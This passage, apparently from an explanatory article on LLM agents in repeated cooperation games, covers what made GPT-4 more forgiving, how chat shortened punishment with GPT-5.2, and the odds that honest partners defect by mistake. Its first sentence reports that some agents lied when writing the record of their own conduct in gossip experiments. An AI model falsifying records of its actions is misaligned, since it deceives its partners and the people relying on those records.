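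If partners write the record of their own conduct, they can lie, as some agents did in the gossip experiments. A log of actions that the software keeps is harder to manipulate.

### Choosing when to forgive

GPT-4 became more forgiving when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player could make mistakes. Changing the cover story, stating an explicit goal or lengthening the game did not make it more forgiving.

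Communication may help too. When people could chat with GPT-5.2 before every round, the average punishment lasted 0.85 rounds, compared with 2.4 without chat. People may have defected differently in the two conditions, so chat might not explain the whole difference.

A partner could abuse either remedy by calling every defection a mistake. Keeping a record of the partner's moves makes this harder. If honest partners defect by mistake in 5% of rounds, about 40% of them will do so at least once in ten rounds, so one defection is poor evidence of bad intentions. Only about 1% will do so three times or more. An agent could therefore forgive the first defection freely and later ones less often. It would also have to record its own moves, because some of the partner's defections may have been retaliation for the agent's mistakes.
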